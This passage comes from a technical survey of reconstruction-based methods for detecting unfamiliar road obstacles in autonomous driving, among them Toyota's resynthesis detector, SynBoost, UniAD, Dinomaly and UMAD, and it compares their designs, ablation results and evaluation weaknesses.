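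JSR-Net was the fastest of the eight detectors that Vojíř and Matas timed, at 0.09 seconds per image, although Mu and colleagues call reconstruction methods "computationally prohibitive". DaCUP took 0.80 seconds. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds, on images with 2.3 times as many pixels, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time. Detectors that don't use reconstruction can also be fast. De Martino and colleagues rebuilt PixOOD with a smaller backbone and ran it at up to 75 frames per second on an embedded computer.

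## Rebuilding the scene from class labels: Toyota's obstacle detector

JSR-Net reconstructs only the road, while the detector in *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka, 2020) reconstructs the whole scene. Its decoder works from the class that a segmentation network estimates for each pixel. If the network labels a crate as road, the decoder generates asphalt in its place, and the crate shows up as a difference between the image and the reconstruction.

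The three researchers work at Toyota and were mainly interested in highways. They cite a Japanese government report of about 340,000 road obstacles in 2018, which people had to find and remove by hand. They wanted a detector for cars already on the market, so they could use only a single colour camera, without stereo cameras, radar or lidar.

### Class labels as the encoding

The encoder is ICNet, a fast segmentation network that sorts the pixels of a 1,280 by 640 image into 20 classes. If the decoder received only the final label map, a black car and a white car with the same outline would have the same encoding, a patch of pixels labelled "car". The map would not record paint, reflections or dents, so the decoder would have to fill the patch with the appearance of a typical car.

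This encoding is large, with 819,200 labels, one for each pixel. It excludes appearance because each label can only hold a class, whereas the values in an ordinary bottleneck can record colours and edges. A label map still preserves shape, so a cow labelled as a person becomes a cow-shaped patch of "person".

Toyota's version is less strict because Ohgushi and colleagues connect the decoder to the layer just before the softmax, so it receives the logits for all the classes instead of a single label. If dry asphalt has a road logit of 9 and wet asphalt has one of 7, both get the label "road", but the decoder can learn to draw them differently. The researchers chose this connection because it improves the copies, which implies that the logits contain information that the labels lack. Some of that information could describe an unfamiliar object. They keep ICNet's weights fixed while they train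 the decoder, so training can't change the logits to encode a copy of the image. But they don't compare detection using logits with detection using plain labels, so the effect of the extra information on detection is unknown.

The decoder follows a design that Chen and Koltun (2017) developed in *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks* to turn label maps into realistic street scenes. It starts on a grid of 4 by 8 positions and doubles the resolution in stages. Each stage combines the features from the previous stage with a copy of the label map shrunk to the right size. The coarse stages keep distant parts of the image consistent, so that a car with one red tail light gets a second red one. Chen and Koltun's main network has 105 million weights, because it has to store whatever the labels don't supply about how roads, cars and trees look.

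### Perceptual difference

Squared pixel error is a poor way to compare such a copy with the original. The decoder can't know that a car was black, and as Chen and Koltun point out, drawing a perfectly realistic white car instead would give a very large error. Toyota's detector therefore uses a perceptual difference, which compares the two images in the features of a pretrained network. The network is VGG-19, a 19-layer image-recognition network, and the difference at each pixel is

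$$L=\sum_{l=1}^{5}U\left(\lVert\Phi_l(I)-\Phi_l(R)\rVert_1\right)$$

Here I is the image, R is the copy and Φₗ is the set of feature maps from the l-th of five chosen layers. The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences across all the maps at each position, and U enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Comparing one simple feature in the image and the copy shows how this differs from pixel error. The feature is the largest step in brightness between neighbouring pixels within a small block. The brightness values are invented.

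| Difference between image and copy | Squared pixel error | Change in the largest step |
|---|---|---|
| Dark car (0.2) redrawn in white (0.9) on a grey road (0.5) | 0.49 | 0.1 at the outline, 0 inside |
| Edge between 0.2 and 0.8 shifted by one pixel within the block | 0.36 at that pixel | 0 |
| Tyre tread with stripes of 0.4 and 0.6 replaced by smooth road (0.5) | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Pixel error ranks the missing tyre last, far below two harmless changes, while the feature ranks it first.

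VGG-19 has many more features than this, from 64 maps in the shallowest of the five layers to 512 in the deepest. The shallow layers respond to colours and exact edge positions, and Toyota's formula adds all five layers without weighting them, so repainting a car still produces some difference. The deep layers respond more to objects and their parts, but their grids are coarse, which blurs the resulting map. In the fourth layer, for example, each position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

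### From differences to an obstacle map

The detector also measures how uncertain the segmentation network is about each pixel, using the entropy of its class probabilities:

$$S=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The anomaly score is the product L × S. Ohgushi and colleagues assume that an unknown object makes the labels ambiguous, which makes the reconstruction worse. Multiplying the two measures removes some false alarms. The corner of a building, for example, often has high entropy because two classes meet there, but the decoder reconstructs it well, so the perceptual difference is low.

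The detector can also miss an obstacle, because the product falls as the segmentation network becomes more confident that the obstacle is road. Suppose a crate has a perceptual difference of 10 because the decoder has replaced it with asphalt, but the segmentation network gives it a 99.9% probability of being road. If the remaining 0.1% goes to one other class, the entropy is only 0.008 and the crate scores 0.08. A building corner with a perceptual difference of 1 and two equally likely classes has an entropy of 0.69, so it scores higher, at 0.69.

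A last step favours objects near the road. It divides the image into superpixels, small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, and gives region i the obstacle score

$$O_i=\alpha_i\sum_j n_jp_j\exp\left(-\frac{r_{ij}^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where αᵢ is the region's average anomaly score, nⱼ is the number of pixels in region j, pⱼ is the average road probability there, rᵢⱼ is the distance between the two regions and w is the median of all such distances. The sum is large when there is a lot of road nearby. If a crate and a treetop both have an anomaly score of 2, but the sum is 50,000 for the crate and 5,000 for the treetop, the crate's obstacle score is ten times as high. The detector flags every region above a threshold.

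### A crate and an unusual van

In a hypothetical example, a crate lies on the highway, and the segmentation network gives its pixels a 0.8 probability of being road and a 0.2 probability of being a second class. The decoder draws asphalt without the crate's corners and slats, so the perceptual difference between the image and the copy is high. The entropy of the class probabilities is 0.50, which is enough to keep the score high when the two values are multiplied. Because road surrounds the crate, the last step raises its score further, and the detector flags it.

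The other object is a three-wheeled delivery van of a kind absent from the training images. The network labels it as a car with a probability of 0.99. The decoder fills its outline with car-like paint, windows and wheels, which look enough like the van to keep the perceptual difference low. The entropy is also low, at about 0.06, so the detector raises no alarm. Unwanted reconstruction in an ordinary autoencoder has the same result, but here the decoder never received the van's details and redrew it plausibly from a nearly correct label.

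Lis and colleagues, who introduced resynthesis from labels for this purpose, show real failures of this type, in which the segmentation network labels animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation. They point out that the label map still contains the obstacle, so the driving system as a whole has a record of it. This is a good answer for animals, because a car should stop for a person too. It is weaker for the hay, which was being transported, because a driving system has little reason to expect vegetation to move.

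Familiar objects can also cause false alarms. Lis and colleagues' detector flagged an odd-looking fence and a dark sky. In Toyota's tests, the segmentation network mislabelled part of a yellow car parked sideways, which spoiled the copy and could have caused a false alarm. Toyota's detector also missed a warning sign attached to a parked emergency vehicle. The anomaly map picked out both the sign and the vehicle's lift, but the step that favours the road suppressed the sign, leaving only the lift.

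### Results on Lost and Found and on Japanese highways

Ohgushi and colleagues first tested the detector on Lost and Found. The table gives the AUROC for pixels on the road and for the whole frame except the camera car.

| Detector | Road only | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, with the superpixel step | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Toyota, without it | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Resynthesis by Lis and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.82 |
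| Boltzmann machine for road patches | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement among several segmentation networks | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The superpixel step made no difference to results on the road but a large difference to results over the whole frame. It adds the assumption that obstacles lie on roads, which is true of this dataset, but it doesn't make the detector better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

A further test removed one measure at a time. The whole-frame AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.92 without entropy, and to 0.94 without the perceptual difference, the only measure that uses the decoder. Redrawing the scene therefore helped, reducing the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 6% to 4%, but most of the performance came from the segmentation network and the preference for the road.

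For highways, the team collected about 5,000 training images without obstacles, 300 validation images and 200 test images. The validation and test sets included real and synthetic obstacles. The team calculated the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over all test pixels. Toyota's detector scored 0.452 with the superpixel step and 0.333 without it. The method by Lis and colleagues scored 0.040, and a version of ICNet trained to recognise obstacles scored 0.197.

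Both comparisons gave Toyota's detector an advantage. The supervised ICNet learned about obstacles from only the 300 validation images, which is very few for a segmentation network. Toyota fine-tuned its autoencoder on the highway scenes, but the paper doesn't mention doing the same for the rival resynthesis method. Even in the best result, the flagged area and the true obstacles overlapped in only 29% of the area they covered together.

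*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes reconstruction methods, including resynthesis, as effective but computationally intensive. In Toyota's detector, redrawing the scene takes up little of the computing time. On a data-centre graphics processor, segmentation and redrawing together took 0.07 seconds, calculating the anomaly map took 1.05 seconds, and the superpixel step took 0.67 seconds. Run one after another, the three take 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 50 metres.

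### Uneven scores for the original method

Lis and colleagues give their generator the final label map, not the logits. Instead of a fixed formula, they use a trained discrepancy network, which takes the image, the generated copy and the labels and marks the differences that matter. To train it without unfamiliar objects, they change the label of a known object in a correct label map (from car to tree, for instance) and redraw the scene. The network learns to find the altered object.

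Vojir and colleagues ran this method on their four datasets, scoring only the road area:

| Dataset | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes part of Lost and Found | 0.667 | 3.1% |
| Road Obstacles | 0.592 | 5.5% |
| Lost and Found | 0.629 | 43.1% |
| Road Anomaly | 0.764 | 48.1% |

Road Anomaly has the best AP but the worst FPR95, so most of its anomalous pixels must stand out clearly while the rest look ordinary. Some of those ordinary-looking pixels may belong to animals that the segmentation network labels as people.

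For Lost and Found, most of the problem is probably that children and bicycles are labelled as anomalies. When the method segments them correctly, it produces a plausible copy and gives them a low score. Chan and colleagues removed the 160 of 1,203 images that had children, bicycles or invalid labels, and the same method then had an FPR95 of 8.8%. They ran a separate evaluation, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 43.1%, but the 43.1% is poor evidence that resynthesis misses lost cargo.

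### Erasing the road patch by patch

A generator that works from labels can only produce the kinds of road in its training images. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by taking the road's appearance from the image itself. The method erases a 200-by-200-pixel patch of road, and a general-purpose inpainting network fills it in from the surrounding area. An obstacle inside the patch disappears, while cobbles or a tree's shadow continue across it.

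If the patch covers only part of an obstacle, the inpainting network can use the visible part to reconstruct the rest, which is again unwanted. The researchers therefore use heavily overlapping patches and average the results at each pixel, giving more weight to patches centred near it. The overlap makes it more likely that a patch covers the whole obstacle, but no patch can cover an object wider than 200 pixels.

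A discrepancy network then compares the original with the inpainted image. Its training images contain people, vehicles and traffic signs cut from Cityscapes and pasted onto the road. The researchers retrained the network with different inputs to find out which parts of the system matter, and also tested the system without the network. The table shows AP on their own Road Obstacles images and on the Fishyscapes validation images.

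| Version | Road Obstacles | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Original and inpainted image | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| Original and image redrawn from labels | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| Original image in both inputs | 0.819 | 0.848 |
| Plain pixel difference, no discrepancy network | 0.153 | 0.211 |

Giving the discrepancy network the same image twice worked better than giving it a copy redrawn from labels, and almost as well as giving it the inpainted road. The network had evidently learned to recognise things on a road without a reconstruction to compare against. JSR-Net also performed nearly as well without its reconstruction loss. Detection therefore depends much more on a well-trained comparison than on the reconstruction.

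The method also depends on finding the road. Its FPR95 on the Fishyscapes test images was 1.0% with the true road outline but 99.1% with an outline from a segmentation network, because the network had left some obstacles outside the road, where the detector doesn't look. The researchers argue that missing these obstacles is safe because a car won't plan a path through an area it hasn't recognised as road.

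More recent generators can edit the whole frame. *Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise in steps, to replace unfamiliar objects in off-road scenes with more typical content. The model also makes slight changes everywhere else, so comparing pixels gave very noisy results. The detector instead compares features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and averages the differences within each segment of the image.

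### Adding segmentation uncertainty

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, explain why resynthesis and uncertainty complement each other. They describe three things that can happen when a segmentation network processes an unknown object:

- It gives the whole object one wrong class, as when it labels a bird as a person.
- It breaks the object into several classes, as when it labels a dog as a mixture of person, vegetation and terrain.
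- It merges the object with the background, as when it labels boxes as road.

The network often labels the bird and the boxes with high confidence, so uncertainty doesn't reveal them, but comparing the original image with a scene redrawn from the wrong labels may. The dog gets a patchwork of labels that the generator can't turn into a coherent image, which makes the copy hard to compare with the original, but the high uncertainty can still reveal the dog.

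The team's detector, SynBoost, therefore uses the perceptual difference and two measures of uncertainty, entropy and softmax distance. The softmax distance is one minus the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so it is 1 when the top two classes tie and 0.15 when their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05. For the perceptual difference, the team divides each layer's contribution by the number of values in that layer, so that the larger layers don't dominate.

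All three maps go into a dissimilarity network, and the final score is a weighted average of the maps and the network's output. Averaging gives the confidently mislabelled crate a much higher score than Toyota's method of multiplying the measures. If all measures run from 0 to 1 and the crate has a perceptual difference of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.01, their product is 0.009, while their equally weighted average is 0.455.

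Di Biase and colleagues train SynBoost's dissimilarity network to flag real objects without a class as well as objects with swapped labels. The real examples come from regions that Cityscapes marks as void because they belong to none of its standard classes. Starting from a version without SynBoost's additions, they introduced the additions in stages and trained each version five times. On the Fishyscapes validation images from Lost and Found, the void regions raised average AP from 0.15 to 0.39, and also feeding the uncertainty maps into the network raised it to 0.58. The weighted average then lowered AP slightly, to 0.55, but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%. The gain from the void regions supports Toyota's complaint that swapped labels poorly imitate the errors that unknown objects cause.

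On the private test images, SynBoost had an AP of 0.432 and an FPR95 of 15.8%, compared with 0.057 and 48.1% for the team's own version of plain resynthesis. Better components also helped. AP on the validation images fell from 0.551 to 0.360 when the team switched to a faster, less accurate segmentation network (ICNet, which Toyota uses) and a lighter generator.

The advantage was less consistent on SegmentMeIfYouCan. On the obstacle track, SynBoost beat plain resynthesis in both AP (0.703 against 0.372) and FPR95 (3.1% against 4.7%). On the anomaly track, where strange objects can be anywhere in the scene, SynBoost's AP was slightly higher (0.564 against 0.523), but its FPR95 was much worse (61.9% against 25.9%).

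### Whether this is still unsupervised novelty detection

Ohgushi and colleagues call their method "purely unsupervised" because it needs no prior knowledge of obstacles. The autoencoder's training is unsupervised in the sense that it uses no examples of obstacles. But the segmentation network learns from images with a class label for every pixel, VGG-19 learned its features from labelled photographs, and the highway threshold comes from 300 images with labelled obstacles.

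The other detectors replace the missing obstacles with stand-ins:

| Detector | Stand-ins for unknown objects in training |
|---|---|
| Toyota | None |
| Resynthesis from labels | Known objects with swapped labels |
| Erasing and inpainting | Known objects pasted onto the road |
| SynBoost | Known objects with swapped labels, and void regions |

Chan and colleagues classify only SynBoost as needing data from outside the known classes, and Di Biase and colleagues concede that by using the void regions they lose the advantage of not needing such data. The distinction is slight, because pasted pedestrians also teach a network to flag things on the road. Researchers have a strong incentive to use outside data, since the best detector in Chan and colleagues' original comparison used it. That detector did no reconstruction, and was trained on examples outside the Cityscapes classes to give uncertain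 labels to unknown objects. It had an AP of 0.855 on the anomaly track and 0.851 on the obstacle track.

Using class labels also changes what counts as novel. For an ordinary autoencoder, anything absent from the training images is unfamiliar, including a car in a new colour. Resynthesis from labels tests whether the label map can account for what is in the image, so it should ignore the new colour and flag an animal that has no class. Chan and colleagues' definition of an anomaly likewise excludes a car in a novel colour. The monitor's performance is also limited by the quality of the segmentation network it is supposed to check.

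## Reconstructing learned features instead of pixels

Toyota's detector uses a pretrained network's features to compare an image with its reconstruction, but its decoder still has to reconstruct the whole street in pixels. In feature reconstruction, a pretrained network turns the image into feature maps, and a second network tries to reproduce those maps rather than the pixels. The difference between the two sets is the novelty score.

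*AD4AD*, a benchmark study from April 2026, tests this approach and several related ones on simulated driving scenes. It dismisses ordinary autoencoders because they reconstruct anomalous regions "with surprisingly low error". It gives no measurement to support this and doesn't test any autoencoder that reconstructs pixels, so its results only compare feature-based detectors with each other.

### From image to feature maps and back

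UniAD, which You and colleagues built for industrial inspection, is a good example of how this works. An image of 224 by 224 pixels goes into EfficientNet-b4, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. UniAD takes feature maps from four depths of this network, resizes them to a common grid of 14 by 14 positions and joins them. Each position then has 272 values, which describe a block of 16 by 16 pixels and its surroundings. A second network learns to reproduce these values on normal images. The anomaly score at position i is the distance between the original features Fᵢ and the reproduced features F′ᵢ:

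$$s_i=\lVert F_i-F'_i\rVert_2$$

UniAD enlarges this grid of scores to the size of the image to show where the anomaly is. To get one score for the whole image, it smooths the scores and takes the highest, so a small object isn't lost in an average over the frame.

The pretrained network has to stay frozen while the second network learns. If both were trained, the first could learn to output the same values for every image, which the second could easily reproduce. When You et al. also trained the pretrained network, UniAD's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.659.

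Features can separate a sofa from asphalt of nearly the same colour. Suppose the road has a brightness of 0.50 and a grey sofa on it has a brightness of 0.52. If a pixel autoencoder replaces the sofa with road, the squared error is only 0.0004. Now suppose the pretrained network has three features, which respond to road texture, to seams and folds, and to furniture shapes, although real features rarely have such tidy meanings. The sofa's values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, but the second network outputs typical road values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance between the two sets of values is 1.33, compared with 0.09 for a piece of real road whose three values are each off by 0.05.

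The middle of a plain cushion is harder to flag, because up close it may look just like asphalt. But the deeper features at each position depend on a wide area around it, including the sofa's arms and outline. *Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026), a paper on spotting foreign objects among coal on conveyor belts, cites earlier findings that in some networks pretrained without labels, the features of each image patch carry cues about whole objects. Researchers have used those cues to find objects without labels.

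All of this helps only if the second network fails to reproduce the sofa's features.

### Eight detectors on simulated roads

AD4AD uses images from AnoVox, a dataset that Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) made with the CARLA simulator. AnoVox has 178 strange objects, including 33 animals and 53 household items such as furniture and cardboard boxes. Most of these are near the centre of a lane, where a car would have to react to them, unlike many of the objects in StreetHazards.

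The benchmark takes 1,850 camera frames from ten AnoVox scenes. Roughly 274 of them (about 14.8%) contain an anomaly, and the detectors train only on normal frames. AnoVox normally places one anomaly in each scene, so the 274 frames probably show only about ten different objects, which makes this a small test. The paper doesn't say whether the training and test frames come from separate scenes. If they don't, a detector may have trained on nearly the same view of the street without the object, which would make the task much easier than on a new road.

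All eight detectors start from a frozen pretrained network, called the backbone. The table gives results for two backbones of similar size, the convolutional network WideResNet and the vision transformer DeiT-Small. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes each patch's features partly from a weighted average over all patches, a step called attention.

| Detector | Source of the anomaly score | WideResNet, image AUROC | WideResNet, pixel AP | DeiT-Small, image AUROC | DeiT-Small, pixel AP |
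|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | Error in reconstructed features | – | – | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| RD4AD | Error in reconstructed features | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| STFPM | Difference from a second network that imitates the backbone | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| CFA | Distance to stored normal features | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| PatchCore | Distance to stored normal features | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
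| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each location | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| FastFlow | Estimated probability of the features | 0.96 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SuperSimpleNet | Training on artificial anomalies in feature space | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Most of the detectors identified which frames contained a strange object, but few could locate it. CFA, which doesn't reconstruct anything, had the highest pixel AP at 0.68. Dinomaly, which does, was close behind at 0.66. SuperSimpleNet did worst, with an image AUROC that fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, when it used the smallest transformer.

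PatchCore's image AUROC is almost perfect, but its pixel AP is close to zero. *AD4AD* attributes this to the way PatchCore stores features without recording where in the picture they belong. That may explain the poor maps, but not how PatchCore picked out the right frames despite them. It may have responded to something else in those frames, such as the stretch of road where the object appeared. This is hard to rule out with only ten scenes.

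The study also computes per-region overlap, which weights small and large objects equally, and the F-measure at the threshold that works best on the test images. It doesn't report FPR95, so readers can't tell how many false alarms these detectors would raise if they had to catch nearly every anomalous pixel.

Dinomaly works just as well with a much smaller backbone, DeiT-Tiny. Its pixel AP is still 0.66, its memory use falls from 149 to 37.6 megabytes, and it takes 19 milliseconds per image on an Intel i5 system. DeiT learned its features from labelled ImageNet photographs, which rules out AD4AD's suggestion that Dinomaly does well here because it relies on features learned without labels. AD4AD also found two recurring weaknesses: Dinomaly tends to miss tiny or distant objects, and its error maps can go wrong on curves.

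RD4AD and Dinomaly both reconstruct features, but their pixel AP differs by a factor of almost four with the same DeiT-Small backbone. The identity shortcut probably explains part of this gap.

### Hiding a position from its own reconstruction

Moving from pixels to features doesn't remove the identity shortcut, since You and colleagues demonstrated it on features. A second network that can copy any feature vector will copy the sofa's as well as the road's.

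One of the networks they tested, a transformer, suffered much less than the others. They attribute this to its learned queries. In simplified form, an attention layer with learned queries computes

$$y=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,x^T}{\sqrt{C}}\right)x$$

where x holds the image's features at every position, C is the number of values per position, and q holds one query for each position. The softmax produces the weights with which each position averages the features of all positions. To copy the input, every position would have to give all the weight to itself, which requires its query to match its own features closely. But the queries are fixed after training on normal images, so they should match unfamiliar features badly. This is a rough argument about a single layer, like their account of the shortcut itself.

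UniAD puts learned queries in every layer of the decoder and adds two more obstacles to copying:

- **Neighbour masking** prevents a position from using its own features or those of its neighbours. The mask covers 7 by 7 positions, so the network has to work out each position from more distant parts of the image.
- **Feature jittering** adds random noise to the input features during training, while the target stays clean. At the recommended setting, the noise is about 1.2 times as large as the feature vector itself, so copying the input would give a very large error.

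You et al. tested these measures on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product, using one network for all 15. The table gives the AUROC.

| Learned queries | Neighbour masking | Jittering | Whole images | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 0.695 | 0.794 |
| First decoder layer | no | no | 0.876 | 0.928 |
| First decoder layer | yes | no | 0.961 | 0.963 |
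| First decoder layer | no | yes | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| Every decoder layer | no | no | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| Every decoder layer | yes | yes | 0.965 | 0.968 |

When a model starts with queries in one layer, any one of the three changes gives most of the benefit, and combining them adds little. We'd expect this if they all prevent the same failure.

Neighbour masking could suit road obstacles. A square object that covers a tenth of the frame is between four and five positions wide on UniAD's grid. For a position at the object's edge, the mask hides almost all of the object, so the network would have to reconstruct that position from the surrounding road. But a truck that fills half the frame would extend well beyond the mask, and one part of the truck could help to reconstruct another. UniAD also has several attention layers, so some information about an object could still reach distant positions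 and return.

### Dropout, spread-out attention and looser matching

*Dinomaly* uses a simpler method for the same goal. Its encoder is a frozen vision transformer, by default DINOv2, which learned its features without labels. The decoder learns to reproduce the features of the encoder's eight middle layers, and four changes make it harder for the decoder to copy them.

The first is dropout, which sets a random fifth of the values in the bottleneck to zero at each training step. The decoder then has to restore complete normal features from damaged ones. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), the follow-up paper, describes the dropped values as artificial anomalies in feature space. Dropout doesn't require engineers to guess what a real anomaly will look like, as pasting defects into training images does.

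The second replaces softmax attention in the decoder with linear attention, which spreads its weights over the whole image. As a simplified example, suppose a position has a similarity of 10 to itself and 1 to each of the other 783 positions on Dinomaly's grid. A softmax gives the position itself 91% of the weight, which is close to copying. Weights proportional to the similarities would give it 1.3%.

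The other two changes loosen the training target. The decoder only has to match sums over groups of layers, not each layer separately. Training also largely ignores the 90% of positions that the decoder already reproduces best, so the decoder is less likely to learn to copy everything exactly.

The ablation results below come from VisA, a set of photographs of 12 kinds of product.

| Version | Image AUROC | Pixel AP |
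|---|---|---|
| None of the four changes | 0.958 | 0.479 |
| Dropout only | 0.974 | 0.504 |
| Linear attention only | 0.957 | 0.479 |
| Matching groups of layers only | 0.964 | 0.468 |
| Ignoring well-copied positions only | 0.969 | 0.495 |
| All four | 0.987 | 0.532 |

Of the changes, dropout matters most. On MVTec-AD, removing it from the complete system lowered the pixel AP from 0.693 to 0.631, almost the same as the 0.630 of the version with none of the changes. Linear attention makes no difference by itself, and matching groups of layers without noise lowers the pixel AP because it makes the decoder's task too easy. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

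These tests use pictures of cables, screws and circuit boards, which vary far less than streets. Dinomaly limits its scope to local defects, such as a damaged cable among good ones, and excludes recognising new classes of object. A sofa on the road falls between these two cases, because it is a new kind of object but changes only one region of an otherwise ordinary scene. Methods for finding local defects could therefore plausibly work.

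The best evidence on this is the gap between RD4AD and Dinomaly on AnoVox. According to Dinomaly's paper, the version without the four changes is very similar to RD4AD with a transformer encoder, so AD4AD's comparison comes close to testing the four changes together on road images. Pixel AP rose from 0.17 to 0.66 with DeiT-Small and from 0.11 to 0.66 with DeiT-Tiny. On VisA, it rose only from 0.479 to 0.532. Street scenes are more varied, which should make models more likely to learn the shortcut and the countermeasures more valuable, but training settings that suited RD4AD badly could also explain a difference this large. Running Dinomaly on AnoVox with each change removed in turn would settle the question.

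### A world model scored segment by segment

*UMAD* (Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues, 2024) still reconstructs pixels, but it compares the reconstruction with the original in several ways, including through pretrained features. It therefore compares pixel errors directly with feature errors on unfamiliar road objects, which AD4AD does not.

UMAD reconstructs scenes with MUVO, a generative world model that turns camera and lidar data into internal values, rebuilds the current scene from them and predicts how the scene will develop given the car's actions. MUVO was trained on simulated drives without anomalies. UMAD compares the reconstruction with the camera image by squared error, SSIM and perceptual difference. It can also measure how much the reconstruction differs from MUVO's earlier predictions for the same moment. U2Seg, a segmentation network trained without labels, then divides the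 image into objects and surfaces, and UMAD gives every pixel in a segment the segment's average anomaly score.

The team tested UMAD on 16 AnoVox scenarios with objects or animals on the road. For comparison, they trained the memory autoencoder by Park and colleagues on simulated driving frames. Memory-augmented autoencoders seem not to have been tested on real footage for detecting unfamiliar objects from a moving car, but this comparison tests one in simulation.

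| Reconstruction | Comparison | Segments | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory autoencoder | Squared error | None | 0.064 | 89.6% |
| World model | Squared error | None | 0.070 | 78.5% |
| World model | Perceptual difference | None | 0.109 | 32.9% |
| World model | Perceptual difference | U2Seg | 0.189 | 56.7% |
| World model | Perceptual difference | SAM | 0.189 | 42.3% |
| World model | Best result | True outlines | 0.299 | 16.9% |

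The second and third rows use the same reconstructions and differ only in how UMAD measures the error. Switching from pixels to features cut the FPR95 by more than half, which is strong evidence that pixel errors missed differences present in the reconstructions.

The difference between the memory autoencoder and the world model is harder to interpret. When both used squared error, the world model did only slightly better, even though it had lidar data and far more training frames. The team trained the autoencoder on every hundredth frame, 2,725 in all, to avoid overfitting and to match the size of the dataset Park and colleagues designed it for.

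Averaging over segments raised the AP but made the FPR95 worse. One possible reason is that the segmentation sometimes merges an object with the road. Suppose that a crate scores 0.8 and makes up 5% of a segment whose other pixels, all road, score 0.1. The average is 0.135, so the crate almost disappears. True outlines from the simulator avoid this problem, and they gave the best results by far. (SAM, a segmentation model that trained on labelled data, came in between for FPR95.)

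The paper's headline result is that the best combination of measures with U2Seg segments reduced FPR95 by 36.9% compared with the memory autoencoder. Perceptual difference without segments reduced it by 63.3%, so the simpler version was better for a system that must not miss obstacles. Keeping only the highest-scoring segment gave the worst results because that segment was often not the strange object.

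Bogdoll and colleagues also report that the quality of MUVO's reconstructions fluctuated a lot, which affected detection. They call UMAD fully unsupervised, but, like Toyota's detector, it relies on a VGG network trained on labelled photographs.

The memory autoencoder's AP of 0.064 is about a tenth of the 0.66 that AD4AD reports for Dinomaly. Both figures come from AnoVox, but they use different sets of scenes, and AP depends heavily on how much of the image the anomalies cover. The gap suggests that reconstructing features works better than reconstructing pixels on these images, but it doesn't measure how much better.

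### Sofas in the pretraining data

One objection to all these methods is that ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and furniture, so the pretrained network has already learned features from objects that are supposed to be unfamiliar. The AnoVox paper by Bogdoll and colleagues describes a related problem with choosing dogs on the street as anomalies. Dogs often appear unlabelled in the training data, so a detector can learn to treat them as normal and miss them.

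The system can flag a sofa on the road even if its pretrained network has trained on sofas. That network's features must distinguish a sofa from asphalt, and having trained on sofas should help. To flag the sofa, the system also needs the second network to reconstruct those features poorly, which can still happen because the second network trains only on ordinary roads.

You et al. provide some evidence for this. They trained UniAD on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect images from the other five. The classes include dogs, cats and trucks, which also appear in ImageNet, so the frozen network had been trained on both the normal and the anomalous kinds of object. UniAD still reached an average AUROC of 0.872 over four ways of dividing the classes. The best competing method that used no outside examples of anomalies reached 0.724.

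*Dinomaly* also worked better with backbones whose features were better for classifying ImageNet photographs. This suggests that familiarity with many objects may not make a backbone worse at revealing anomalies, though the result is for product defects, not whole objects.

The second network may learn to reproduce the features of unfamiliar objects if its own training data contain them. A company that trains on millions of unlabelled frames from its cars will have some dogs and lost cargo among them. AnoVox argues that a real dataset of that size would certainly contain anomalies, which is one reason it uses a simulator, where researchers can control exactly what counts as normal.

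The opposite case may be more dangerous, because an object unlike anything in the pretraining images may produce weak or uninformative features that the second network could easily reproduce. Zhou, for example, measured small features for unfamiliar images. Dinomaly's error measure avoids the problem of small features by ignoring the length of the feature vectors, but it can't detect a difference that the backbone's features don't capture.

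AnoVox provides little evidence about this case because many of its objects are everyday animals and household goods that large photo collections are likely to include. A direct test would be to pretrain one backbone on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without furniture, then compare how well the same detector finds sofas with each. The UMAD team has proposed a related experiment, training the VGG network on the same driving data as the world model.
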